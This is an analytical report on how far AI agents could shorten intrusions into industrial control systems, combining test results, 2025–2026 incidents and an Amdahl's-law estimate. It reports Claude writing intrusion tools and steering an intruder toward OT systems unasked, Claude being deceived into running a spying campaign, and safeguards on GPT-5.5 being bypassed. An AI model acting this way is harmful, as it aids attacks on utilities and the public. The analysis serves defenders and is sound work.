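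Other features of the tests make the agents look weaker. Most tests limit how much computing the agents can use, and many use a simple setup that gives them little help in organising long tasks. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards on the US models in their comparison to measure the models' full ability. A criminal using the public version of such a model would face those safeguards, but The Decoder reports that AISI's experts found a way around GPT-5.5's in only six hours. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

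### Which stages the tests cover

The table matches the tests to the seven stages of an intrusion. A test appears in more than one row if it involves more than one stage.

| Stage | Closest tests | Best published result |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation before access | Sabin on Frenos, for planning only | Successful plans in about 90% of attempts |
| First access | AISI's narrow tasks, for some of the skills | All six of the longest tasks, every time |
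| Movement through the IT network | The Last Ones, and the defended networks of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | 7 of 10 undefended, and sometimes nothing against a full defence |
| Crossing into OT | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10, undefended |
| Learning the process | Zhou and colleagues, for small simulated processes | 38 of 48 runs, each within an hour |
| Building and testing | Kovacs on Forescout's experiment | Hours of work, and a ruined device |
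| Acting | Cooling Tower and Zhou and colleagues | 3 of 10, and 38 of 48 |

The evidence is strongest for movement through IT, where several groups have tested many models on networks of different sizes. It is weakest for building and testing, which took at least 63 days in the Triton case. Even successful tests rarely show how much time an agent would save. AISI has expert times for its tasks but reports the agents' results as success rates. Zhou and colleagues counted actions but did not time a human engineer on the same controllers.

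## Has AI already shortened real intrusions?

AI has sped up parts of at least one real intrusion into a utility, but no published case shows that it shortened the time to impact. The intruders who clearly relied on AI caused no known disruption to a physical process. The attackers who did disrupt water systems in 2026 mostly got in through controllers that anyone could reach from the internet, and investigators have not shown how much AI helped them.

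### The water utility in Monterrey

In late February 2026, researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from a break-in at several Mexican government organisations. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* lists 11 of these organisations and a municipal water utility as victims, and dates the campaign from December 2025 to February 2026. SC Media reports that the intruders stole nearly 195 million taxpayer records, but that Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute have dismissed the reported breach.

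Gambit asked Dragos to examine the intrusion at the utility, which serves the Monterrey metropolitan area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes more than 350 recovered files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. Investigators usually have to infer an attacker's methods from traces on the victim's computers. Here they had the attacker's own tools, and could see which model had done which job:

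- Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion and wrote, tested and revised the tools.
- OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data and produced structured reports in Spanish.

The main tool was a 17,000-line program, written entirely by Claude, with 49 modules based on publicly known techniques. Claude kept adding to it and fixing its failures during the intrusion. Within two days, a second program, for controlling the machines the intruder had taken over, went from a basic version to one that Dragos calls production-grade.

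An intruder entered a water utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to explore it. Claude identified a server that linked office and plant systems, and rated it an important target because it was probably close to the utility's operations. The intruder had not asked it to look for OT, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. Dragos says Claude identified the server within hours of the intruder's first access to the office network. Dragos found no sign that the intruder knew much about OT, so Claude apparently supplied that knowledge.

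Claude studied the manufacturer's documentation and ran two rounds of automated login attempts, but none succeeded, and the intruder went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that anyone had accessed the control systems or seen how the plant was running. Of the seven stages, AI helped with movement through IT and with an unsuccessful attempt to cross into OT. Finding the server sooner did not get the intruder past its login page, so the case provides no measurement of time to impact.

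Dragos estimates that Claude compressed "days or weeks" of tool-building into hours. That could be a fourfold speedup, if two days became 12 hours, or a 168-fold one, if three weeks became three hours. Dragos compared the tool-building with how long such work traditionally takes, and the search for OT with "a typical manual operation", but it timed neither.

A skilled intruder might never have written those 17,000 lines, because the techniques were public and existing tools could probably have done much of the work. AI would have saved such a person far less time than it would have saved someone who could not have built or used such tools at all. Unit 42 also describes a smaller role for the models. Summarising Gambit's report and a later one by the security company CloudSEK on related activity in June, it says the attackers used several models to troubleshoot problems during their campaigns.

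### The August advisory on Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) issued advisory AA26-231A, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. It warns that unnamed attackers are using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers in US factories, energy and water systems, chemical plants and other sites. CyberScoop's *AI-fueled attacks pose ‘active threat’ to water, other sectors, U.S. agencies warn* quotes Michael Garcia, a former senior CISA official, who said it was the first alert he had seen about AI scripts aimed at OT.

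The agencies think the attackers are probably preparing for later disruption. The attackers are testing their tools on particular controller models and reading data from the devices to understand the sites. Of the seven stages, this covers preparation, first access, some of the building and the start of learning the process. The agencies list the damage that could follow but do not report any.

They credit AI with only part of the attackers' progress:

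| Part of the work | What makes it easier, according to the agencies |
|---|---|
| Finding controllers | Public scanning services, and devices that are open to the internet |
| Getting in | Outdated software, poorly separated networks, and default or barely configured logins |
| Writing and revising tools | AI, with public information and open-source software |
| Adapting to defences | AI |

The agencies say AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working tools. They give no durations, so the time saved can't be calculated from the advisory. Their advice also deals mostly with the first two rows. They urge owners to take controllers off the internet, update them, strengthen logins and watch for unusual activity, and warn that some owners may not know their equipment is exposed. Siemens told Smart Industry (*U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used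 AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs*) that the advisory describes no new flaws in its controllers. The company said attackers were using new techniques on devices that owners might have set up or run insecurely, and a spokesman confirmed that "new techniques" referred at least partly to the AI-generated code.

Brian Proctor, chief executive of Frenos, the company that tested how well models plan attacks, goes further. He told Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*, that AI had shortened the step from a published flaw to a working script for people who could not have written one. In his view, these attackers now need only time, and less and less of it. According to Sivesind (2026), in *OT/ICS Report*, a summary of Dragos' annual report, the median time from the disclosure of a flaw to a public exploit was 24 days in 2025. A much lower figure for 2026 would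 support Proctor's claim, but it would show a change in preparation time, not in time to impact.

The values stored in a controller may not be enough to reveal which equipment they belong to or how the process will respond, so Proctor overstated the case in telling CyberScoop that an attacker who has mapped a controller's data "understands your process". An attacker who watches the values for weeks can work some of this out, and AI could help with the analysis, but the agencies don't say whether these attackers have done so.

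### The 2026 attacks on US water systems

The campaign against US water systems is a better place to look for an effect on time to impact because it disrupted physical processes. By late July, CISA was seeing many more attacks on water controllers. According to the CISA alert carried by Water Online's *CISA Urges Water And Wastewater Systems Sector To Protect OT*, attackers had locked operators out or disconnected the devices, and some utilities had to issue boil-water notices and run their systems by hand for long periods. One coordinated attack hit more than 30 municipal systems in Minnesota within a week. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that US intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably responsible. The two countries were in the fifth month of a military conflict.

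In August CISA said that attackers had targeted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems in July. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) adds that at least 12 states were affected and that CISA knew of no significant disruption. It concludes that these were largely attempts to gain access and look around, which is hard to reconcile with the boil-water notices. CPO Magazine reports that some utilities lost pressure or had flooding, though the water was safe. In NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, Lee, the head of Dragos, said he could not recall another time when so many targets had operational impact at once.

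Internet exposure explains most of this. The typical victim had connected a controller directly to a cellular modem. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* reports that the FBI and the EPA advised utilities to take controllers off the open internet and set strong, unique passwords. In CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, Nikita Shah blames default passwords, missing authentication and equipment connected to the internet. She calls the attacks opportunistic disruption, and her explanation does not involve AI.

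The case for AI's involvement is indirect. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) notes that the AI-generated scripts in the August advisory target a type of device that was central to the water attacks. According to Greig, the advisory appears to extend the same campaign beyond water. But the agencies did not say who was behind the activity against Siemens controllers, so it is unclear whether the same group was responsible.

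The preparation for the water attacks was slow. On 30 November Unit 42 published research on CyberAv3ngers, the Iran-linked group that claimed them. According to ThreatRoundup's summary, *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026), the group spent 18 months building tools to tamper with controllers from several manufacturers. One of its servers gained support for another manufacturer's equipment each month from March to June 2026. Shah says the attackers used access dating as far back as January 2025, 18 months before the July attacks. Musheno's *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (2026), also for CSIS, calls the attacks "months in the making".

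Eighteen months is close to the 575 days that Idaho National Laboratory gives for the 2015 blackout in Ukraine, although the two figures measure different things. The attackers may have spent most of the 18 months preparing, then disrupted each utility soon after reaching its controller. If they had held access to some utilities since January 2025, the time to impact at those utilities was about as long as in the slowest known sabotage cases. Either way, this campaign is not evidence that intrusions are getting shorter.

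Opportunistic tampering is also the type of attack where AI can save the least time, because such attacks already took minutes to hours before AI agents existed. Faster tool-building could let a group attack more kinds of equipment and more victims in the same month. A campaign with over 100 targets fits that pattern, but scanning services and 18 months of preparation could also explain the number.

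A British case is even less clear. Axios cites a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers broke into a UK power plant and caused a four-day shutdown at about the time the attacks on US water systems began. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Axios he had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind both. He said the type of plant and the devices involved were still unknown.

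### The espionage campaign of 2025

AI has done more in reported attacks on office networks than in any reported attack on OT. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected, stopped and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports in *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack* that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently, after being convinced that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. The attackers tried to get into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, government agencies and chemical manufacturers.

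In Monterrey a person worked with Claude by prompt and response, while in the espionage campaign people left most of the operation to the model. This means that in 2025 an attacker with enough skill and resources could already hand over most of the work in IT networks to a model. The attackers were after information, so they didn't need the later stages that take up much of a saboteur's time, such as building and testing a way to disrupt a plant.

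The 80 to 90% figure is Claude's share of the operation and doesn't show how much time the attackers saved. People might have needed weeks to choose targets and review results while Claude did the rest in hours. The campaign's breadth may be more informative. One group with limited staff worked on about 30 targets, which would otherwise require a large team. Working on targets in parallel would also shorten the pauses in which attackers are busy with another victim.

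### Do the experts disagree?

Dragos says that autonomous AI attacks on industrial systems are "not currently observed in adversary activity" in OT, and that current models give attackers no new OT-specific abilities. The agencies, Proctor and others see the 2026 cases as evidence that AI is already making attacks faster. Mueller told Axios that attackers might once have had to obtain the devices or study technical manuals before targeting the devices. Diana Kelley of Noma Security said AI was lowering the time, cost and expertise needed to exploit existing weaknesses.

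Most of this disagreement is about emphasis. Dragos itself concludes that AI "evidently compresses" the time between a break-in on the office network and an attempt on the plant, but it denies that the attackers are autonomous. The August advisory does not contradict that, since it describes people using AI to write scripts. The experts Axios interviewed also agreed that AI has not fundamentally changed how attackers get in.

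A page advertising Dragos' report on Monterrey says that an AI "autonomously identified, assessed, and targeted industrial control systems", and Dragos calls the case the first documented AI-assisted attack on an OT environment. According to its own investigation, Claude found the server without being asked to look for OT, but a person directed the operation and nobody reached the control systems. Dragos, Nozomi, Noma and Frenos all sell security products or services, so each has some reason to make the threat sound urgent. Dragos' caution about autonomy is more credible because it runs against that interest.

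The evidence supports the claim that AI has shortened single tasks, such as writing tools and sorting through a network, but doesn't yet support it for whole intrusions that end in disruption. Dragos' denial describes what attackers have been seen doing, which may lag well behind what the models can do. In AISI's tests, an agent could already sometimes complete a short simulated attack on a control system.

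### How long would it have taken without AI?

To show that AI shortened an intrusion, an investigator would need to know how long the same attacker would have taken against the same victim without AI. That information is missing from every case here.

An attacker's earlier operations could be a rough substitute, but the attackers in the clearest cases have no known history. Dragos found no link between the Monterrey intruder and any group it tracks, and the agencies did not say who was targeting the Siemens controllers. Even when an attacker's history is known, a speedup may have causes other than AI. Sandworm's attacks on Ukraine's grid plausibly became two or three times faster between 2016 and 2022 without AI. If a language model had been available in 2021, analysts might well have attributed the speedup to it.

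The Monterrey intruder did not ask about OT and seems to have known little about it, so without AI they might have taken the utility's data and left. In that case, AI led to an extra attempt on OT but did not shorten an intrusion. Dragos thinks this matters more widely because far more attackers know IT than OT. The effect would first appear as more attempts on OT, many by people who lack the skill to finish, and the average time to impact might not change.

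Large collections of cases do not show whether AI has shortened intrusions either. Mandiant's median time to detection rose in 2025. Kutscher suggests that attackers had become better at evading defences, whereas Mandiant's full report mainly attributes the rise to the mix of cases. Either way, attackers could have worked faster without lowering the median.

Some intrusions that involved AI are probably missing from the public record. Anthropic could detect the espionage campaign because the attackers used its model, and Dragos could examine the Monterrey tools because Gambit had recovered them. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computers leaves no record with a developer. Investigators could then mistake a fast intrusion for the work of a large or experienced team. They could also overestimate how much AI helped, because an AI-written script on a victim's computer doesn't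 show how much time AI saved the attacker.

### Access brokers as a rival explanation

Attackers can also save time by dividing the work. Access brokers break into networks and pass the access to other groups. Dragos describes SYLVANITE as a broker that quickly exploits new flaws in internet-facing equipment, often before owners install the fix, then hands its footholds to VOLTZITE, which has OT expertise. Dragos came across SYLVANITE while responding to incidents at US electric and water utilities, and says it observed a handover directly. It says specialised teams like these "compress breach-to-impact timelines". Sivesind, summarising the same report, describes the change as "from weeks to mere days". Dragos attributes the faster timelines to the division of labour, not to AI.

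The claim has two weaknesses. First, neither SYLVANITE nor VOLTZITE is publicly known to have caused a disruption, and VOLTZITE overlaps with Volt Typhoon, which is known for holding access without using it. "Days" therefore can't be a recorded time to impact, though it can describe how soon the second group could start its work, or how soon it could act if it wanted to. Second, Sivesind's article also quotes Derek Fisher, the founder of Securely Built, who says that attackers on OT are patient and sometimes stay undetected for years.

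The second weakness is that the division of labour is old. Dragos attributes both Ukrainian blackouts, in 2015 and 2016, to KAMACITE, which gains access, and ELECTRUM, which causes the disruption. Each attack still took at least six months. A broker can shorten the stages before the handover, but the second group still has to learn the industrial process and build the attack.

The best example of attackers quickly causing disruption from an earlier foothold is the small Polish heat and power plant. They reached it through a wind farm and disrupted it 11 days after their first trace there. Dragos attributes the Polish attacks to ELECTRUM, while CERT Polska links them to a different group, so it's unclear whether a broker took part. CERT Polska found almost no role for AI in the campaign, so existing access and a modest aim were enough for such a quick attack.

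AI and specialisation can each lead to a quick move from office to plant. In Monterrey, Claude supplied some of the OT knowledge that a second group would otherwise have brought. If models become good enough at this, one intruder could do the work of both groups. Investigators who saw a quick move would then have to find out whether a second team was involved before they could tell which was the cause.

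## How much could AI agents shorten the whole timeline?

By the end of 2028, capable AI agents could plausibly cut the time to impact of planned sabotage by between a sixth and three fifths. Ransomware attacks could become two to six times faster. Opportunistic tampering already takes only minutes or hours, so agents could save little time there. No published case measures any of these changes directly. The estimates combine test results with the durations of past intrusions, and they depend mostly on how much of an intrusion consists of work that agents do well.

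### Judgements for the seven stages

A stage's speed-up is the calendar time it takes without AI divided by the calendar time it takes with AI. In the table, "large" means a speed-up of more than five, "moderate" means more than two and up to five, and "small" means two or less. Both times are for the same attacker, so a speed-up can't be calculated for a beginner who could not have finished the stage without AI.

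| Stage | Likely speed-up | Confidence | Effect on time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation before access | Unknown | None | None, because the clock has not started |
| First access | Large, where the way in is a known flaw | Medium | Almost none, because the clock starts on entry |
| Movement through the IT network | Large | Medium | Weeks in a slow campaign |
| Crossing into OT | Moderate | Low | Days to weeks |
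| Learning the process | Moderate | Low | Weeks |
| Building and testing | Small | Low | Days to weeks |
| Acting | Small | High | Hours at most |

Parts of the preparation should go much faster. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (2026) argues that, before any intrusion, a model can turn public material into a profile of a plant that may be more accurate than the defender's own. But the group that claimed the 2026 attacks on US water systems spent 18 months building its tools while capable models were widely available, which is reason to doubt a large overall gain. Investigators have dated preparation in so few cases that any single figure for the overall gain would be a guess.

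For first access, the best evidence is how long attackers take to use a software flaw after it is disclosed. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in 2025 that this had shrunk to days and that AI would almost certainly reduce it further. But many intruders don't use a new flaw. The Colonial Pipeline criminals used an old account, and the attackers in Ukraine sent emails and needed someone to open them, which AI can't make happen sooner.

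The evidence that agents could shorten intrusions is strongest for movement through IT. The best models can take over AISI's undefended office network in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports a simulation by Unit 42 in which agents completed a whole ransomware attack in about 25 minutes. It also reports that the average time attackers took to steal data fell from nine days in 2021 to about two in 2024. Most of that drop came before agents could do much, so people evidently had room to work faster without them.

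The slack is also the best reason to doubt that agents would shorten intrusions much. A human expert would need less than three working days for AISI's office network, while the intruders at the large Polish power plant spent seven to ten months in a real one. Real networks are harder than AISI's, but not a hundred times harder, so most of those months can't have been continuous hands-on work. The intruders probably spent much of the time being cautious, working on other victims and deliberately waiting. An agent that did the hands-on work in an hour wouldn't remove most of that delay unless the attacker also decided to hurry.

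The speed-up of about three for the crossing into OT is an average over very different outcomes. At the Monterrey utility, Claude quickly found the server that linked the two networks, but nobody got past its login page. On AISI's control-system range, the best model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AI agents might get an attacker through a weak boundary weeks sooner, but a strong boundary might hold however fast the attacker works.

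Agents also look promising at learning the process. GPT-5.5 usually caused the intended effect on small simulated processes within an hour, though it was given a description of the process. In a real plant, an agent may have to wait to observe some behaviour. A heating network, for example, runs differently in October and January, although old records might help. Learning a process also requires access to the target, validation and operational judgement, all of which *SoK* (2026), a review of research on advanced AI and critical infrastructure, concludes attackers still need even though models lower the expertise required.

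Building and testing is probably the long stage that AI agents would shorten least. Writing the software may take hours instead of weeks, as Forescout's experiment and the Monterrey tools suggest, but the attackers at the Petro Rabigh refinery spent two months testing on real equipment. The main reason to think that "small" is too low comes from Poland, where attackers used a destructive program that was only three days old. An attacker who will accept a crude effect may not need much building or testing.

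The final action leaves almost nothing to save, because attackers already tend to finish it within hours.

### Amdahl's law and an illustrative intrusion

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that the processors can share. The rest takes as long as before and soon accounts for most of the running time. The same arithmetic, now called Amdahl's law, applies to any job that consists of stages. For an intrusion it is:

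new duration = (time in stage 1 ÷ speed-up of stage 1) + (time in stage 2 ÷ speed-up of stage 2) + … + waiting time

Compression is the old duration divided by the new one. The example below uses the 185-day average from Idaho National Laboratory's case studies as its total, but its division into stages is invented because no real case has a date for every stage. The speed-ups are based on the judgements above.

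| Part of the intrusion | Before | Speed-up | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and movement through IT | 40 days | 10 | 4 days |
| Crossing into OT | 25 days | 3 | About 8 days |
| Learning the process | 60 days | 3 | 20 days |
| Building and testing | 40 days | 2 | 20 days |
| Waiting | 20 days | None | 20 days |
| Total | 185 days | 2.6 overall | About 72 days |

A tenfold speed-up in the IT network saves 36 days, while a threefold speed-up in learning the process saves 40 because that stage is longer. If agents removed access and IT movement entirely and changed nothing else, the intrusion would still take 145 days, a compression of only 1.3. Impressive results on office networks are therefore weak evidence of how long a sabotage campaign would take.

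Learning, building and waiting make up 83% of the time that remains after the speed-ups. The next table shows which assumptions matter by changing them one at a time.

| Assumption | New duration | Compression |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 72 days | 2.6 |
| Access and IT movement 100 times faster instead of 10 | 69 days | 2.7 |
| Building and testing no faster | 92 days | 2.0 |
| Learning the process no faster | 112 days | 1.6 |
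| Only access and IT movement faster | 149 days | 1.2 |
| Waiting takes 60% of the 185 days, same speed-ups for the rest | 134 days | 1.4 |
| All the work instantaneous, 20 days of waiting | 20 days | 9.3 |

The share of time spent waiting affects the compression most. If waiting took up 60% of the original time, or 111 days, the compression could not exceed about 1.7 even if the work were instantaneous. Usually only the attackers know this share, and it varies a lot. The attackers apparently waited for about 17 of the 102 to 131 days of the October 2022 intrusion in Ukraine, and for four of the 11 days at the small Polish plant. At most of Volt Typhoon's victims, waiting seems to have taken up nearly all of the time.

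These two cases also allow a rough check against real durations. With the example's speed-ups, the October 2022 intrusion would have taken 48 to 51 days, a compression of 2.1 to 2.6. The Polish intrusion would have taken a little over six days, a compression of 1.7. These compressions are hypothetical, but they are close enough to the illustrative result to suggest that it doesn't depend much on the invented split.

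The formula leaves out several things:

- **Overlap.** It assumes that the stages follow one another. If the attackers in the example learned the process and built their means of disruption entirely in parallel, the total would fall from 72 days to 52.
- **Failed attempts.** An agent that works ten times as fast as a person but succeeds in only 3 of 10 tries ends up about three times as fast, and only if the victim gives it time to try again.
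- **Human decisions.** *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on risks from general-purpose AI, finds that people still set the strategy, divide the work and step in when models make mistakes. The time they need for this doesn't shrink with the agent's.
- **Dates set by others.** If an order fixes the day of the attack, faster work shortens the intrusion only if the attacker also enters later.

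Overlap makes the formula underestimate how much agents could shorten the timeline, and the other three make it overestimate this. Failed attempts probably cause the largest error for a careful attacker, since a mistake in OT can stop the plant and end the campaign, as it nearly did at Petro Rabigh.

### What this means for each type of campaign

The ranges below cover intrusions up to December 2028 in which attackers use capable agents throughout and victims defend themselves about as well as they do now. The typical recorded intrusion will change less, because some attackers will use AI badly or not at all.

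A campaign to cause planned physical damage spends most of its time on the stages where the evidence that agents can help is weakest, and often on waiting. Agents seem most likely to shorten the whole timeline by a factor of 1.2 to 2.5, with about 60% confidence. That would cut the median for the five sabotage cases in Idaho National Laboratory's record from 120 days to between 50 and 100. The example's factor of 2.6 is close to the top of the range because it assumes that only 11% of the time is waiting and that every stage goes well. If the true factor is outside the range, it is probably lower, because attackers who hold their access until a crisis would shorten their timeline very little. The timeline could shorten more if agents become good at learning whole plants from records, or if attackers settle for cruder effects, as Sandworm did in October 2022. In the second case, AI would account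 for only part of the reduction, because the attackers would also be doing less work.

Ransomware is the opposite case, because the criminals need almost no knowledge of the industrial process and do nearly all their work in the IT network, where agents are strongest. If nine tenths of such an intrusion were IT work and agents did it ten times as fast, the whole intrusion would take about a fifth of the time. But the criminals also have to copy large amounts of data, decide what to demand and find time for each victim, and not all of that speeds up equally. Agents would likely shorten the whole intrusion by a factor of two to six, with about 65% confidence. The mean of the laboratory's five ransomware cases would then fall from 43 days to between one and three weeks. Attackers have already made similar gains without agents, so a fall of this size is plausible but would be hard to attribute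 to agents.

The victim company's reaction limits how much sooner an intrusion can have a physical effect. At Colonial Pipeline, faster criminals could have delivered the ransom note days earlier, but the shutdown would still have depended on the staff's decision.

The forecast is firmest for opportunistic tampering because these attacks already take little time. AI agents will probably save the attackers less than a day per victim (about 90% confidence). Any larger effect would be on the number of victims, which time to impact doesn't measure.

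### Why task-length doublings don't halve intrusions

The length of task that AI models can complete has been doubling every few months, but intrusions cannot keep halving in length at the same rate if attackers have to spend part of them waiting. Suppose the doubling takes four months and the illustrative intrusion halves in length at that rate. It would fall from 185 days to 23 in one year, about three in two years, and nine hours in three years. After only 13 months, it would be shorter than the 20 days that the attacker spends waiting.

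The difficulty of the tasks a model can do doesn't show how fast it does them. A model whose limit rises from two hours to four can do harder tasks, but it doesn't necessarily do the two-hour tasks any faster. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives one doubling time for this kind of limit as an upper bound and warns readers not to treat the report as a forecast.

Once agents can finish a stage, being able to handle longer tasks adds little there. An agent that can handle 200-hour tasks would take over an office network more reliably than one limited to 20-hour tasks, but the office network is only one part of the intrusion. Further gains would have to come from stages with longer or messier tasks, such as learning how a plant works. Nobody has measured how long experts need for those tasks, so the doubling time can't be used to estimate when agents could do them.

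Increases in the length of task that agents can complete can shorten an intrusion in sudden steps, however. An agent that fails near the end of a stage may save the attacker little time, because a person has to take over, but one that finishes the stage may save a lot. The best model made this kind of jump on AISI's control-system range within weeks. Even if task length grows steadily, intrusion times could therefore stay the same for a year and then fall sharply, at least in the part of the timeline that isn't spent waiting.

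### What official forecasts measure

Most published forecasts cover whether something will happen or how harmful it will be, with very little on how long an intrusion will take.

In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, NCSC judges it almost certain that AI will make parts of intrusions more effective and efficient. It considers fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely" by 2027, which means roughly a 25 to 35% chance on the UK intelligence community's probability scale. It says skilled attackers would have to stay involved. It also expects AI to contribute to a higher threat to critical infrastructure, particularly to OT with weaker security.

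These judgements don't estimate how long an intrusion takes. Intrusions could become much faster even if NCSC is right about automation, because an attack could take half as long and still need people at every important decision. An attack that needed no people could also still spend months waiting. The only interval in the assessment is the one between a vulnerability's disclosure and its exploitation, which covers the period before first access.

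The 2025 judgement on automation looks weaker after the spying campaign that Anthropic reported six months later and the first complete takeover of AISI's office network in April 2026. Neither was a fully automated advanced attack on a defended target, so the judgement could still prove correct, but such an attack now looks more likely than it did when the agency made the judgement. The assessment itself warned that technical surprise was likely.

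Its successor, NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, released in November 2026, extends the outlook to 2028. According to AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026), Britain will likely face AI attacks on its critical infrastructure by 2028, possibly including AI-powered malware for ransomware. On the same probability scale, "likely" means roughly 55 to 75%. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) adds that the agency thinks China is probably best equipped to carry out such operations.

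A single three-week ransomware attack using AI-written malware could make this forecast come true, but it would not show that AI can shorten sabotage, which takes months. The warning is mostly about old weaknesses. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the agency's chief, Richard Horne, as saying that "we have collectively got away with tech on the cheap". In a June speech, reported in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, Horne had already warned that by 2028 attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology across critical infrastructure at scale. This concerns first access and the number of victims, where agents have the least effect on time to impact.

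NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the review's chapter on AI, comes closest to a forecast of speed, though it gives no figure. The agency considers it "highly likely" that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient and let them operate at a larger scale, but unlikely that it will fundamentally change their goals. If goals stay the same, governments that hold access for a future crisis will presumably keep doing so, and the waiting time will remain. That supports forecasting only a modest shortening of the timeline for planned sabotage.

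In June, intelligence agencies in five countries similarly warned that advanced AI is likely to raise cyber risk for governments and businesses over the coming months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026). "Risk" combines how often attacks happen with how much harm they do, so it could rise sharply even if each intrusion took as long as before.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, mainly reviews existing evidence. It found strong evidence that criminals and states use AI in their operations and that AI was contributing to faster and larger attacks, but it could not establish how much AI contributed. Thefts of data and login details had increased, but the report judged AI's role in them limited and probably secondary to other causes. It found no reports of a fully autonomous attack in the real world, because models lost track of where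 they were in long sequences of steps and failed to recover from simple errors.

That last finding needs updating. Models have now finished long sequences in AISI's tests, and by July the press had reported a ransomware campaign run entirely by a language model. The finding about causes has held up better, because no later publication isolates AI's effect on the length of an intrusion.

### A model of risk, with no clock in it

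The most detailed quantitative work is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a study led by SaferAI that models nine kinds of attack. In two of them, a highly capable group moves from IT to OT to sabotage infrastructure, at a small facility in one and a large facility in the other. For each kind of attack, the expected yearly damage is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a success causes.

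The researchers first estimated each quantity for a world without useful AI. They then asked how each estimate would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty on two public security benchmarks. Nine human experts answered this for one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other scenarios, including the two on infrastructure, a language model answered in the role of five different experts, and a human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

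With the best AI of October 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, including both infrastructure ones. For large facilities, the experts simulated by a language model thought that current models gave little help with sophisticated techniques, but that a model able to solve every benchmark task probably would help. The human and simulated experts disagreed widely where the study could compare them. In the ransomware scenario, the humans expected a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues call their numbers illustrative and caution against treating them as a forecast.

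The four quantities do not include duration. The closest is the number of attempts per attacker, since a group whose intrusions took half as long could in principle attempt twice as many. The number of attempts was not the largest cause of change in any scenario. The simulated experts thought that the risk of attracting the police and a lack of infrastructure would hold attackers back. If they were right, attackers would not use all the time they saved for more attacks.

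The model also differs from Amdahl's law in that it multiplies the probabilities of success at each step, so doubling any one of them doubles the chance that the whole attack succeeds. Amdahl's law adds up the time each stage takes, so halving a short stage barely changes the total. AI that helped only with first access could therefore double the number of successful attacks while leaving their length almost the same, so an increase in modelled risk is not evidence that attacks take less time.

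### When vendors say that weeks have become minutes

Security companies make the most dramatic claims about time, and these usually refer to a single step of an intrusion. Palo Alto Networks' *Protecting OT Environments from Frontier AI-Powered Attacks Starts with Operational Risk Prioritization* (2026) reports that AI is compressing the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation "from weeks into minutes". A few paragraphs later, it describes the same change as weeks to days, and increasingly days to hours. Even a drop to minutes would shorten only the period before first access.

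Shortening that period may matter less for OT because plants are slow to install fixes. Palo Alto Networks notes that they often take months to do so and may have only one or two planned outages a year. If a plant installs a fix after 180 days and attackers need 24 days to produce a working tool, the median Dragos gave for public exploits in 2025, the plant is exposed for 156 days. If attackers need only minutes, it is exposed for almost 180 days, about 15% longer.

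Speckmiear (2026) goes further in *The 30-Minute Exploit*, written for Dispel, a company that sells remote access to OT. He claims that AI has cut reconnaissance and exploitation from weeks to minutes. He starts from a World Economic Forum article that gives 15 minutes for finding and exploiting a flaw, and acknowledges that this figure describes software in general and that industrial sites can slow an attacker down. The 30 minutes for OT is his own extrapolation from that figure, yet later in his own article he presents it as established fact.

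Even if Speckmiear is right, the effect on sabotage would be modest. In the illustrative intrusion, cutting access and movement through the IT network to half an hour in total would still leave 145 days. His claim fits tampering with exposed devices much better, but such tampering was already fast. He supports his argument with the agencies' August advisory on Siemens controllers, which gives no durations.

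*Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) calls agentic AI an "attack compression technology" because it reduces the time, skill and cost needed to move through an attack's phases. But an attack that needs less skill may take just as long, or longer if a less skilled person carries it out instead of an expert. *SoK* concludes that the amount of time saved depends on the target's complexity, the attacker's tools, the operator's skill and the realism of the setting. The vendors' fastest figures come from simple targets and artificial settings, whereas a campaign of planned physical damage involves a complex target and a real plant.

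## Would a faster intrusion be harder to catch?

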